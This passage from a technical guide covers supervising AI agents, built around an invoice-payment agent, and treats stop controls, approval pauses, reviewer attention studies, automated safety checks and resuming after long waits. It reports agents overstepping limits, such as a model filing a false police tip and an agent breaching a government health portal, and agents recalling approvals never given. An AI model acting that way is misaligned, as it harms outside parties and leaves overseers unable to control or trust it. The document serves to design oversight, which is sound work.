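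This rule misses an agent that varies its search slightly each time, so the harness also needs a cap on total calls. The cap should apply to the task as well as the run. Symphony limits an agent to 20 turns per session by default, but if the ticket is still open when the session ends, the scheduler can start another about a second later. An agent that never changes its ticket's status could therefore keep getting new sessions.

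### Stopping an agent

In Symphony, operators can also use the board to stop agents. If someone moves a ticket out of the active columns, the scheduler stops its agent at the next check, normally within 30 seconds. Moving the ticket to "Canceled" or another final status also deletes its folder, while moving it to a status such as "Human Review" keeps the unfinished work for someone to inspect.

This control depends on the tracker. When the scheduler can't read the tickets' statuses, it leaves the agents running and tries again at the next check. That is sensible for coding agents, because otherwise a brief tracker outage would stop them all. For an agent that makes payments, the operator needs a second way to stop it, such as disabling its credential in the payment system. That works even if the harness has frozen or the model doesn't follow an instruction to stop. It should also work from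 a phone, so that the operator doesn't have to run to a computer, as Summer Yue did while OpenClaw was deleting emails.

The operator should be able to stop work on one invoice, one agent, or every agent that uses the payment system. In each case, the harness should block new actions immediately but still record the result of any request already sent. If it kills the program instead, the operator won't know whether the last payment went through.

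### How many agents one person can watch

Researchers who study how people control several robots at once have a simple formula for this, which they call fan-out. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot can work acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time, *I*, is how long a person then needs to set it going again. Each robot goes through a cycle of length *N* + *I* and occupies the person for *I* of it. If the robots take turns perfectly, the number that one person can handle is

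(*N* + *I*) / *I*

The same arithmetic applies to software agents. If an agent works for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, one operator can handle 60 / 3 = 20 agents. But the operator also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes another 2 minutes, interaction time rises to 5 minutes and the operator can handle only 62 / 5, or about 12 agents. Losing eight agents to those 2 minutes is a strong argument for a display that helps the operator recover the context quickly.

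The formula also implies that, under OpenAI's earlier limit of three to five sessions per person, agents ran unattended for only two to four times as long as each interruption took. Symphony appears to have helped mainly by lengthening neglect time, because engineers stopped steering the agents partway through. Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge that without that steering, some agents produced work that missed the point entirely, and that difficult or ambiguous tasks still needed an engineer in the session.

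However, several agents may need help at once, so the operator will sometimes fall behind. Even if 12 agents needed help independently and at random, an agent would wait about 11 minutes in a standard queueing model with the same averages. Waits are much longer when agents stop for a shared reason. If the payment system fails, all 12 may stop at once. If the operator then spends 5 minutes on each, the last one waits 55 minutes and the average wait is 27.5 minutes. The display should group agents that have stopped for the same reason, so that the operator can deal with one outage instead of 12 separate alerts.

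The formula also assumes that the operator notices immediately when an agent needs help and can work at full capacity all day. A company should therefore assign each operator far fewer agents than the formula allows, particularly at month-end, when more invoices arrive and more of them have problems. If one agent holds 200 invoices, the operator has to attend to the invoices, so counting agents greatly overestimates how much one operator can handle.

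### Two actions that took months to surface

Fan-out doesn't show whether an agent has done something wrong without asking for help. In the fall of 2026, two AI companies each reported such cases among agents they were running internally.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had gone no further. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to October 7, 81 days after the submission. Anthropic's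 *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have, and describes the real-world impact of the cases it covers as minimal.

A list of every form the agent had sent, grouped by website, might have revealed the tip the next day. The list would be long for an agent that visits pages at random, so software would have to put police, courts and emergency services at the top. If the agent had also identified itself as an AI in the submission and given a contact at Anthropic, the police could have reported the problem first.

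In the second case, someone had asked an OpenAI agent to research medical spending. On June 19, Australian time, the agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

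Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long," according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He dated the breach to July 18, but the tabled documents put it a month earlier. The government also opened an inquiry that would examine why its own security agencies had not noticed the breach.

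Different records might have shortened each part of the delay. During the first 54 days, a log of outside systems that had refused the agent access would have been useful. The agent had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, and an alert on that refusal could have led someone to look at the run. During the 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email, an ordinary task record for the incident might have helped, with a holder, a deadline and "notify the agency" as the next step. The timeline doesn't make clear whether OpenAI had one.

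Neither case proves that better records would have worked. Both companies run agents on a scale that no accounts department will approach, and an alert is useful only if someone reads it. The invoice agent's operator has a much easier job, with perhaps a few dozen outside actions to review each day. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A supplier may well notice a wrong payment before the company does, so the agent's payment notices should include the phone number of someone who can stop the agent.

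## Deciding where the agent must stop for a person

An approval pause lets a person stop a wrong payment before the agent sends it. Without one, an operator or supplier may notice the mistake only afterward. But each pause takes someone's time and delays the work, and people who get too many requests stop reading them, so a company has to choose which actions are worth a pause.

### Six places for a pause

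| Where the agent stops | What a reviewer can catch | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | Any bad action, if the reviewer is still reading | Mistakes that follow a long run of harmless requests |
| Before using certain tools | Every misuse of those tools | Harm done with a tool nobody thought to list |
| Before actions that are costly and hard to undo | The most expensive single mistakes | Small mistakes that add up, and actions the company has misjudged |
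| Once, when the agent presents a plan | A wrong goal, scope or method | Problems that appear only after work starts |
| When the agent is unsure | Gaps and contradictions the agent has noticed | Confident mistakes |
| Afterward, with a right to undo | Mistakes that show in the result | Anything nobody can reverse |

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. This way, nobody has to predict which action will go wrong. But a reviewer who has just approved 60 harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one closely.

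*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (2026), by the software developer Holloran, shows how to attach the pause to a tool with one line of code in OpenAI's kit for building agents. But actions that use the same tool can differ in how much harm they could do. The invoice agent can use its email tool to ask a buyer a question or to promise a supplier early payment. Holloran recommends sorting actions by how bad a mistake would be. Drafting an email needs no approval, sending one might need it for new recipients or bulk mailings, and moving money always needs it. If nearly everything an agent does falls into the last group, the agent probably has too much access, and removing tools works better than adding approval prompts.

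In *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), the design firm AI Guild Blue proposes that an agent interrupt a person only for actions that are both costly and irreversible. The agent would carry out costly but reversible actions and list them in a digest, which someone reads at a set time. But the same action can be reversible in one case and not in another. For example, a company can usually recover a double payment from an honest supplier, but not from a fraudster.

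Approving a plan works well when software can enforce it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments in a chemistry laboratory. Before it starts, a person approves one card showing which samples it may use, the objective, the budget and the method. The software then checks each step against the card without asking the person again. The finance manager could similarly approve a batch of 30 matching invoices, and the harness would allow only those payments, in the approved amounts and to the approved accounts.

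Checking only at the end is the most common arrangement, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). It suits work that a person can undo, and a company can make more of its work undoable. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins for this purpose. A payment system could also hold each payment until 5 p.m. so that the manager has time to cancel it.

### When asking is worth the cost

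Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices the mistake, and *c* the cost of the review and the delay. If the agent acts without asking, the company loses *pL* on average. If the agent asks, the company pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average to mistakes the reviewer misses. Asking is cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

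Suppose 1% of payments are wrong, the finance manager notices 60% of the wrong ones, and each review costs $15. Asking for a review is then worth the cost if a wrong payment would lose more than $15 / (0.01 × 0.6) = $2,500. If our full $12,400 invoice is at risk, the review saves $74.40 on average, about five times its cost.

If the manager is overloaded and notices only 10% of mistakes, the threshold rises to $15,000. Reviewing the $12,400 invoice now saves $12.40 on average, which is less than the review costs. The company should respond by sending the manager fewer requests, so that the manager has time to read them, rather than by letting $12,400 payments through unchecked.

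For example, if a month has 20 payments of $12,000 and 80 of $1,000, and the manager reviews only the large ones and notices 60% of mistakes, the reviews prevent $1,440 of losses on average and cost $300. If the manager reviews all 100 and notices 10% of mistakes, the reviews prevent $320 of losses on average and cost $1,500.

*L* is the loss that remains after any correction, which may be far less than the payment if the supplier would return the money. *p* varies between invoices. If 5% of invoices with new bank details are fraudulent, it is worth asking about those above $500. The cost *c* should include the harm done when the manager occasionally refuses a valid payment.

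The formula also treats each payment separately. An agent that misreads one invoice from a supplier will probably misread the others, so the same mistake may occur in 50 payments of $900. If Marsh lets the agent pay small invoices without approval, she should also cap their weekly total and have someone check a random sample afterward.

This simple rule is related to one that Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, published in 1999. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected value. Doing nothing was best when the probability was low, going ahead was best when it was high, and asking was best in between. The invoice agent has to pay valid invoices eventually, so it chooses only between asking and acting. The rule here also includes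 the chance that the person answers wrongly, which matters a great deal.

### How people review in practice

Most agents in business use stopped often for a person in 2025, and may still. *Measuring Agents in Production* surveyed people who build agents between July and October of that year. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. The survey's other prominent figure is that 74% of systems rely on people to evaluate the agent's work. That figure comes from 31 answers and doesn't measure how often people approve actions.

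Experienced users let an agent do more without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for programmers at their desks, but this kind of supervision would not work for an invoice agent that runs for three minutes while nobody is watching.

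The same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, but it could not see what happened afterwards. If agents paused only for irreversible actions, most would rarely stop, though an agent whose job is to send money would stop more often.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If 1% of requests are wrong, someone who notices 60% of mistakes approves 99.4% of requests, and someone who notices 10% approves 99.9%. Over 200 requests, the first person would refuse about one and the second would probably refuse none. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do read some requests, but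 people may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Both changes could reflect fading attention or better code, since the agents received updates during the same months.

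Experiments with known errors avoid this problem. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests.

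An academic experiment found better but still poor results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible tests, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent was a better sign of careful review than confidence was.

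A visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a warning about one bad invoice won't keep a manager attentive for long.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the actions a model had flagged, which included all seven. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

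The people who approved every action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, and those who saw only flagged actions refused 54%. The third group, which set rules, chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then refused only 33% of the unrequested actions it was asked about. It also received fewer requests than the first group, 10.9 per person against 18, so fewer requests alone did not make people stricter. The sessions averaged 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue, and Yan added some participants to the third group without random assignment. A company that sets a rule to "ask" postpones a decision it could settle in advance with a ban like Marsh's on paying accounts outside the supplier list.

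The results give a range of values for *d*. The last column shows the loss above which asking would pay if 1% of actions were wrong and each review cost $15:

| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught | Asking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's group that approved every action | Actions the user had not requested | 60% | $2,500 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers | Hidden defects in code | 39% | $3,800 |
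| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | One dangerous command | 14% | $11,000 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | One dangerous command | 5% | $30,000 |

None of these people were checking invoices, and whether to buy a lounge pass is partly a matter of taste. The 60% in the earlier calculation is therefore at the optimistic end, so a company should measure its own reviewers before relying on it.

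### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent that asked only when it needed to would solve much of this problem. Testing for this takes two measures, because an agent can ask too little or too much. Recall is the share of necessary questions that the agent asks, and precision is the share of its questions that are necessary.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that addressed one of these gaps. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that addressed a gap) and recall (the share of gaps closed), 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so an agent that does badly on either scores low. An agent that closes four of five gaps with 50 questions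 has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and a score of 14.5%.

The best of four models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 57.5% on the database tasks. It solved 91% of them in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. In a separate test where the model could read the task and ask questions but not look at the database, its recall of missing information fell from 61% to 11%. It had found most of the gaps only by doing the work, so a manager who approves a plan before work starts will miss the same gaps.

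Newer models have the same weakness. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested seven models on 130 incomplete requests on a simulated phone, such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agent could find the restaurant in the user's history but had to ask about the time and the number of guests. Claude Opus 5 did best, asking for 44% of the details that only the user knew, and about 66% of what it asked for was necessary. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for only 11% of those details. Adding a step for clarifying the request led agents to ask for more of what they needed, but also to ask more unnecessary questions.

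In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of the tasks that involved finding information, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. On tasks that involved taking an action, the agents asked in only 78% of the cases where the user had told them to check first, so the harness has to enforce any required pause.

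When an agent guesses correctly, its owner may not notice that it guessed. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which agents ended up with the right item after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, at least two readings of the request still fitted when the agent chose. An invoice agent might likewise pick the right one of two similar orders several times, and its owner would see only correct payments until it picked the wrong one.

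Training can improve the questions an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding good questions, and it asked better ones and completed more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

For now, an agent's questions are a useful addition to fixed pauses but can't replace them. The harness should force a pause for conditions that software can check, such as new bank details, a first invoice from a supplier, or a total that differs from the order. The agent can ask about anything else it notices.

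### What the approval screen must show

An approval request often consists of the agent's own explanation, such as "I'm paying the supplier's invoice, which the buyer has confirmed." The same model chose the action and wrote the explanation, so if it has misunderstood the invoice, the explanation will repeat the error. Holloran recommends showing the exact action and its details, and using ordinary code to work out the impact. In his example, "Refund $940.00 of $94.00," a reviewer can see the mistake at once, whereas "I'm processing the customer's refund" would hide it.

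For the $12,400 invoice, the finance manager's screen could look like this:

| What the manager sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Pay $12,400.00 to Norwell Components, account ending 4471 | The payment request itself |
| This account is on the supplier list and has not changed in 14 months | The supplier list |
| The order was for $11,250.00. The invoice is $1,150.00 higher, for express freight. | The order and the invoice |
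| The buyer accepted the freight charge on Thursday. The colleague's request for it is attached. | The task record |
| The company has made no other payment for this invoice | The payment system |
| The manager can cancel the payment until 5 p.m. | The payment system |
| "The freight charge was the only difference." | The agent's own note, labeled as such |

More explanation does not necessarily help people catch an agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

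The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but managers liking a screen still isn't evidence that it works.

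What the person can do when the agent stops also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product for building agents that offers two kinds of check. One lets the person confirm the proposed action, and the other lets them change its details or add information before it goes ahead. The second would suit a manager who wants to pay the $11,250 now and dispute the freight charge. A manager who can only approve or refuse may approve the whole amount to avoid a delay.

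Even a good approval screen is useless if its buttons don't control the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes tracing one request through the whole system to check that the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, that a refusal blocks every route to the action, and that any change to the action requires a new approval. The author's own approval queue failed this audit. An operator could try it on the invoice agent by refusing a test payment and checking whether the agent can still add it to a batch. Deciding how long an approval should stay valid while the agent waits is part of designing the pause.

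### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can measure *d* by giving its reviewers false requests that contain a known mistake. The mistakes should resemble the errors that would cost the most, such as an altered bank account, a duplicate invoice or a total ten times too high. The harness must mark each false request with a flag hidden from the reviewer, and the payment system must be unable to carry it out. If the reviewer approves one, the harness records the miss and shows the reviewer what was wrong.

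That feedback may be the most useful part. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they caught 18 of 35 in the second round. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so feedback seems to improve people's checking more than their sense of how well they check.

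If the manager catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate of *d* is 60%, but the true value could reasonably be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. That puts the threshold for asking between about $1,900 and $3,750. Planting 20 errors at two a month takes ten months. Planting them faster would shorten the test, but the more frequent errors would keep reviewers unusually alert and make the estimate too high.

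Marsh should tell the finance manager that the tests exist, but not when they will come. Managers who discover the tests themselves may start to treat every odd request as a test, including a real fraud. The first response to the results should be to send fewer requests or improve the screen. A manager who expects to be punished for missing a test has an incentive to refuse anything unusual, which would delay valid payments to suppliers.

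The harness can also record how long a request was open before the manager answered. An approval two seconds after opening is a warning sign, but a long time proves little, because the manager may have been away. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the typical time from review request to answer rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell.

### Whether better models need fewer pauses

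If a better model reduced the share of wrong payments from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold for asking would rise from $2,500 to $25,000, assuming reviewers stayed as attentive. The agent would then pay our invoice without approval. Anthropic made a similar argument when it changed Claude Code's default to auto mode in August 2026. In this mode, a separate model checks risky actions and blocks the dangerous ones. After a block, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user.

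Anthropic reports that this automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands its testers had seen. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only six that it had allowed, so adding those reviewers to the check would have raised the number caught to 943. People had also been avoiding the old pauses by starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off entirely.

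The check does less well on mistakes that real agents have made. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early version missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

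The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything that would cause serious harm.

There are also reasons to keep some pauses however good the models become. Reviewers may miss a larger share of mistakes as mistakes become rarer, so the remaining pauses need more care. Companies give better agents larger jobs, which raises *L*. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect review to stay necessary because people often change their minds about what they want while the agent is working. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much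 autonomy an agent has, whatever its capabilities. *Measuring Agents in Production* suggests that human involvement may remain a deliberate part of the design.

Fraud also complicates the case for fewer pauses. A thief who learns that the company pays matched invoices below $25,000 without approval will send invoices for $24,000. A larger share of payments just under the threshold would then be wrong, even if the model had improved. Some approvals, such as the finance manager's signature on a large payment, commit the company's money as well as catch errors. Accuracy doesn't give a model the authority to make that commitment.

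The case for removing pauses is strongest for small, routine actions, where tired reviewers catch little and the company can recover from a mistake. Marsh requires approval for every payment. She could reasonably drop this requirement for invoices under $2,500 that match their orders and go to an account the company has paid before, and raise the limit as the agent's error rate falls. The manager should still approve payments to new bank accounts, whatever the amount.

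## Pausing, waiting for an answer and resuming

On Thursday at 2:02 p.m., the agent asks the finance manager to approve the $12,400 payment. The manager answers on Monday at 11:30 a.m., about 93 hours later. In between, the server may restart, a developer may install a new version of the program, and someone may change the supplier's bank details. Most agent frameworks can pause an agent with a line or two of code. It is harder to make sure that the payment made on Monday is the one the manager approved, and that it is still correct.

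### The pause step by step

An approval that goes well has seven steps:

1. The harness stores the proposed action, which is to pay $12,400.00 to Norwell Components, account ending 4471. It also stores the grounds, such as the order, the delivery record and the buyer's reply, and gives the request an ID.
2. It sends the manager the request with that ID.
3. It ends the run and releases the computer.
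4. The manager answers. The harness checks that the request is still open and that this person may approve this amount.
5. A new run starts, possibly on another server, and loads the stored proposal.
6. The harness checks that the facts behind the proposal still hold.
7. The harness sends the payment request, and the payment system marks the approval as used.

The harness has to store the request before sending it. If it emailed the manager first and then crashed, the manager could approve a request that the harness had no record of. *Callback*, a reference page from Amazon Web Services, describes the same order. The software stores the pause and receives an ID, passes the ID to whoever must answer, and then shuts down. A crash after storing the request can still stop it from reaching the manager, so the harness should retry the message. The manager may then get it twice, which does no harm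 if both copies carry the same ID.

The stored request should be small. Depot, which makes tools for building software, ran into AWS's limit of 256 kilobytes per stored result. The usual solution is to store a document's ID and fetch the document later. But if someone can replace the file behind that ID, the company can't show what the manager approved. The harness should also store a fingerprint of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents change.

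### Replaying a log of finished steps

Durable execution handles much of the storing and reloading. The developer divides a program into steps, and an engine writes each step's result to a log when the step ends. After a crash or a wait, the engine restarts the program from the beginning. When the program reaches a step whose result is in the log, the engine supplies that result instead of running the step again. The program gets back to where it stopped with the same values as before, and continues.

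For the invoice, the two runs would look like this:

| Step in the program | Thursday | Monday, after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Runs, and the log stores the text | The text comes from the log |
| Ask the model whether it matches the order | Runs, and the log stores the reply | The reply comes from the log |
| Send the approval request | Runs, and the log stores the message ID | The ID comes from the log |
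| Wait for the manager | The log shows an open wait, and the program stops | The manager's answer is in the log |
| Check the facts again | Not reached | Runs |
| Send the payment request | Not reached | Runs |

The *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* from Temporal, a company that develops such an engine, shows how a program that handles a pizza order recovers from a crash. The program looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends the bill. If the computer running the program fails partway through a task, Temporal schedules the task again after a time limit (10 seconds by default). The program then restarts and reuses the results of finished steps from the log.

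Replay works only if the program requests the same steps in the same order each time. In another of Temporal's examples, a program draws a random number and waits four hours if it is 50 or more. It draws 84 on the first run and starts a timer. On replay it draws 14 and skips the timer, so its request no longer matches the log and the replay can't continue. By default, Temporal keeps retrying, which gives a developer time to repair the program. For the invoice, the failure would look like an approved payment that never goes out, so the operator needs an alert for it.

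The current date causes the same problem. Suppose a line of the program, outside any step, sends the supplier a message if the invoice is overdue. If the invoice becomes overdue between Thursday and Monday, Monday's replay tries to send a message that the log doesn't contain. AWS's *Basic concepts* therefore tells developers to put random numbers and the time inside steps. Calls to a language model belong there too, because the model may answer differently the second time. Storing its reply keeps the decision the same on replay and avoids paying for the call twice.

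### Checkpoints and what vendors promise

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state at one point, such as the end of a step. Bhagwat, who founded the company that makes the agent framework Mastra, describes its checkpoints in *What are durable AI agents?* When a test order paused for a manager's approval, Mastra saved a 1,059-byte checkpoint containing the original input, each step's status and output, and the reason for the pause. A new process with access only to the database then loaded the checkpoint and finished the order.

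van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, argues that such checkpoints solve only a small part of the problem. Suppose a tool calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database, and the process dies after the email. With a checkpoint from before the tool started, the agent repeats all three actions. With a log of each action, it continues at the database.

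Van Dongen writes for Restate, which makes a durable execution engine, but other companies' documentation supports part of the argument. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, confirms that LangGraph restarts the whole node (its name for a step) where a pause occurred. However, a log prevents the repetition only if the developer made each of the three actions a separate step. A developer using checkpoints can also divide the work into smaller steps. Neither method covers a crash after the email is sent but before the software records it. Bhagwat concedes that such a crash can cause the action to be repeated.

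The argument is stronger when it comes to detecting failures. A checkpoint library runs inside the agent's process and stops when that process crashes, so something else has to detect the crash and start a new run. Bhagwat agrees that the checkpoint alone can't do this. Detection matters more when the process crashes while working than during an approval pause, because after a pause the manager's answer starts the next run anyway.

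Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, a Google tutorial, promise that an agent will "wake up exactly where you left off." AWS and LangChain use similar phrases. Their own explanations of the mechanism are more modest:

| Software | Where the program starts again | What it doesn't repeat |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The beginning of the node that paused | Nodes that had finished |
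| Mastra | The beginning of the step that paused | Steps that had finished |
| AWS Lambda durable functions | The beginning of the program | Steps with a stored result |
| Temporal, after a crash | The beginning of the program | Steps with a stored result |

The agent in Saboo and Dong's tutorial prepares new employees for their first day, and waits for them to sign documents and for laptops to arrive. Saboo and Dong report that after days of inactivity, models often recall approvals that nobody gave, though they provide no figures. They sensibly store the current step outside the conversation and show it to the model whenever the agent resumes. But they claim that the agent can't skip a step because "the state machine enforces the sequence." In the code they print, the sequence is a set of instructions to the model, and the one tool they show in full changes the current step without checking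 what it was. An invoice agent built this way could still pay an invoice before anyone approved it, so the payment tool itself has to check for the approval.

### Code that runs again after the answer

LangGraph's pause command raises an exception, the signal a program normally uses to report an error. The exception ends the node's code, and LangGraph catches it and saves the state, but not the exact position inside the node. When the answer arrives, LangGraph therefore runs the node again from its first line, and this time the pause command returns the answer. CloudWeGo's *Eino*, another framework, also runs the node again, but replaces its original input with an empty value unless the developer saved it.

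Any code before the pause therefore runs at least twice. If the node adds a line to the task record, emails the manager and then pauses, it adds another line and sends another email when the manager replies "yes". A reply in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, calls this "the contract" and suggests moving work that must happen only once into a separate node.

A repeated model call can do more harm than the repeated email. Suppose one node has the model draft the payment and then pauses for approval. On Thursday the model drafts a payment of $12,400, which the manager approves. When the node restarts on Monday, the model drafts the payment again, perhaps to a different account. The pause command then returns "approved" for a draft the manager has never seen. To prevent this, one node should draft the payment and store it, the next should ask for approval,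 and a third should make exactly the stored payment.

Two questions in one node can also get mixed up, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. For example, a node might ask the buyer about freight if the freight charge is unresolved, and then ask the manager to approve the payment. When the node runs again, the record shows the freight charge as settled, so the code skips the first question. The buyer's "yes" is still first in the list of answers, so the node takes it as the manager's approval. LangChain warns developers never to skip a pause this way.

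Repeating a question in a loop inside the node is wasteful too. The node replays one round after the first answer, two after the second, and so on. If the manager needs four attempts to type a valid amount, the node replays ten rounds in total, including every model call and message in them. LangChain recommends asking once per run of the node and returning to the node if the answer is invalid.

### What goes stale during the wait

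LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause, before the agent changes anything. Durable execution makes this easy to forget. The program has to look up the supplier's account on Thursday to show it on the approval screen. On Monday, it gets Thursday's account from the log. It will run without an error and send the money to an account that the supplier may have closed. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* makes the general point in a heading, "Durable is not the same as correct." The program needs to look up the account again in a new step after the wait.

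For the invoice, these checks would be enough in most cases:

| What was true on Thursday | Where the harness looks on Monday | If it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The account on the supplier list ends in 4471 | The supplier list | Ask for a new approval |
| The supplier wants $12,400 | New mail and credit notes from the supplier | Send the invoice back for checking |
| Nobody has paid this invoice | The payment system | Don't pay, and tell the operator |
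| The finance manager may approve this amount | The staff directory and approval limits | Ask someone who may |
| The agent may send payments of this size | The agent's current limits | Stop and ask Marsh |

Holloran adds that the person who approves an action must also be allowed to perform it. Otherwise an employee who isn't allowed to send $12,400 could do so by approving the agent's request. The harness has to check this permission both when the person approves the request and when it carries out the action, because the person may change jobs while the request is waiting.

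The manager's information can also go out of date. If the supplier cancels the freight charge on Friday, a manager who opens Thursday's request on Monday will approve $1,150 too much. The approval screen should load current facts when the manager opens it, and the harness should store what the screen showed. A full check just before payment then catches changes made after the screen loaded.

These checks should cover only facts that could change the decision. If a manager has to approve the payment again because the supplier has a new phone number, they will soon stop reading the requests.

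A new version of the program can change the meaning of stored data. In van Dongen's example, an agent stores a fraud score of 10 from a tool whose maximum score is 10, so the transaction looks highly suspicious. While the agent waits, a developer replaces the tool with one whose maximum is 100. When the agent resumes, it reads the stored 10 as low risk and raises no error. Restate avoids this by finishing each run on the version it started with. But a run that waits six weeks then keeps any bug that the new version fixed.

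For invoices, it may be simpler to discard the paused run after an upgrade and let the new version prepare the payment again from the task record. The manager's approval can remain valid if the payee, account and amount are identical; otherwise, the agent asks again. The same rule works when the company switches to a new model.

### Making an approval valid once

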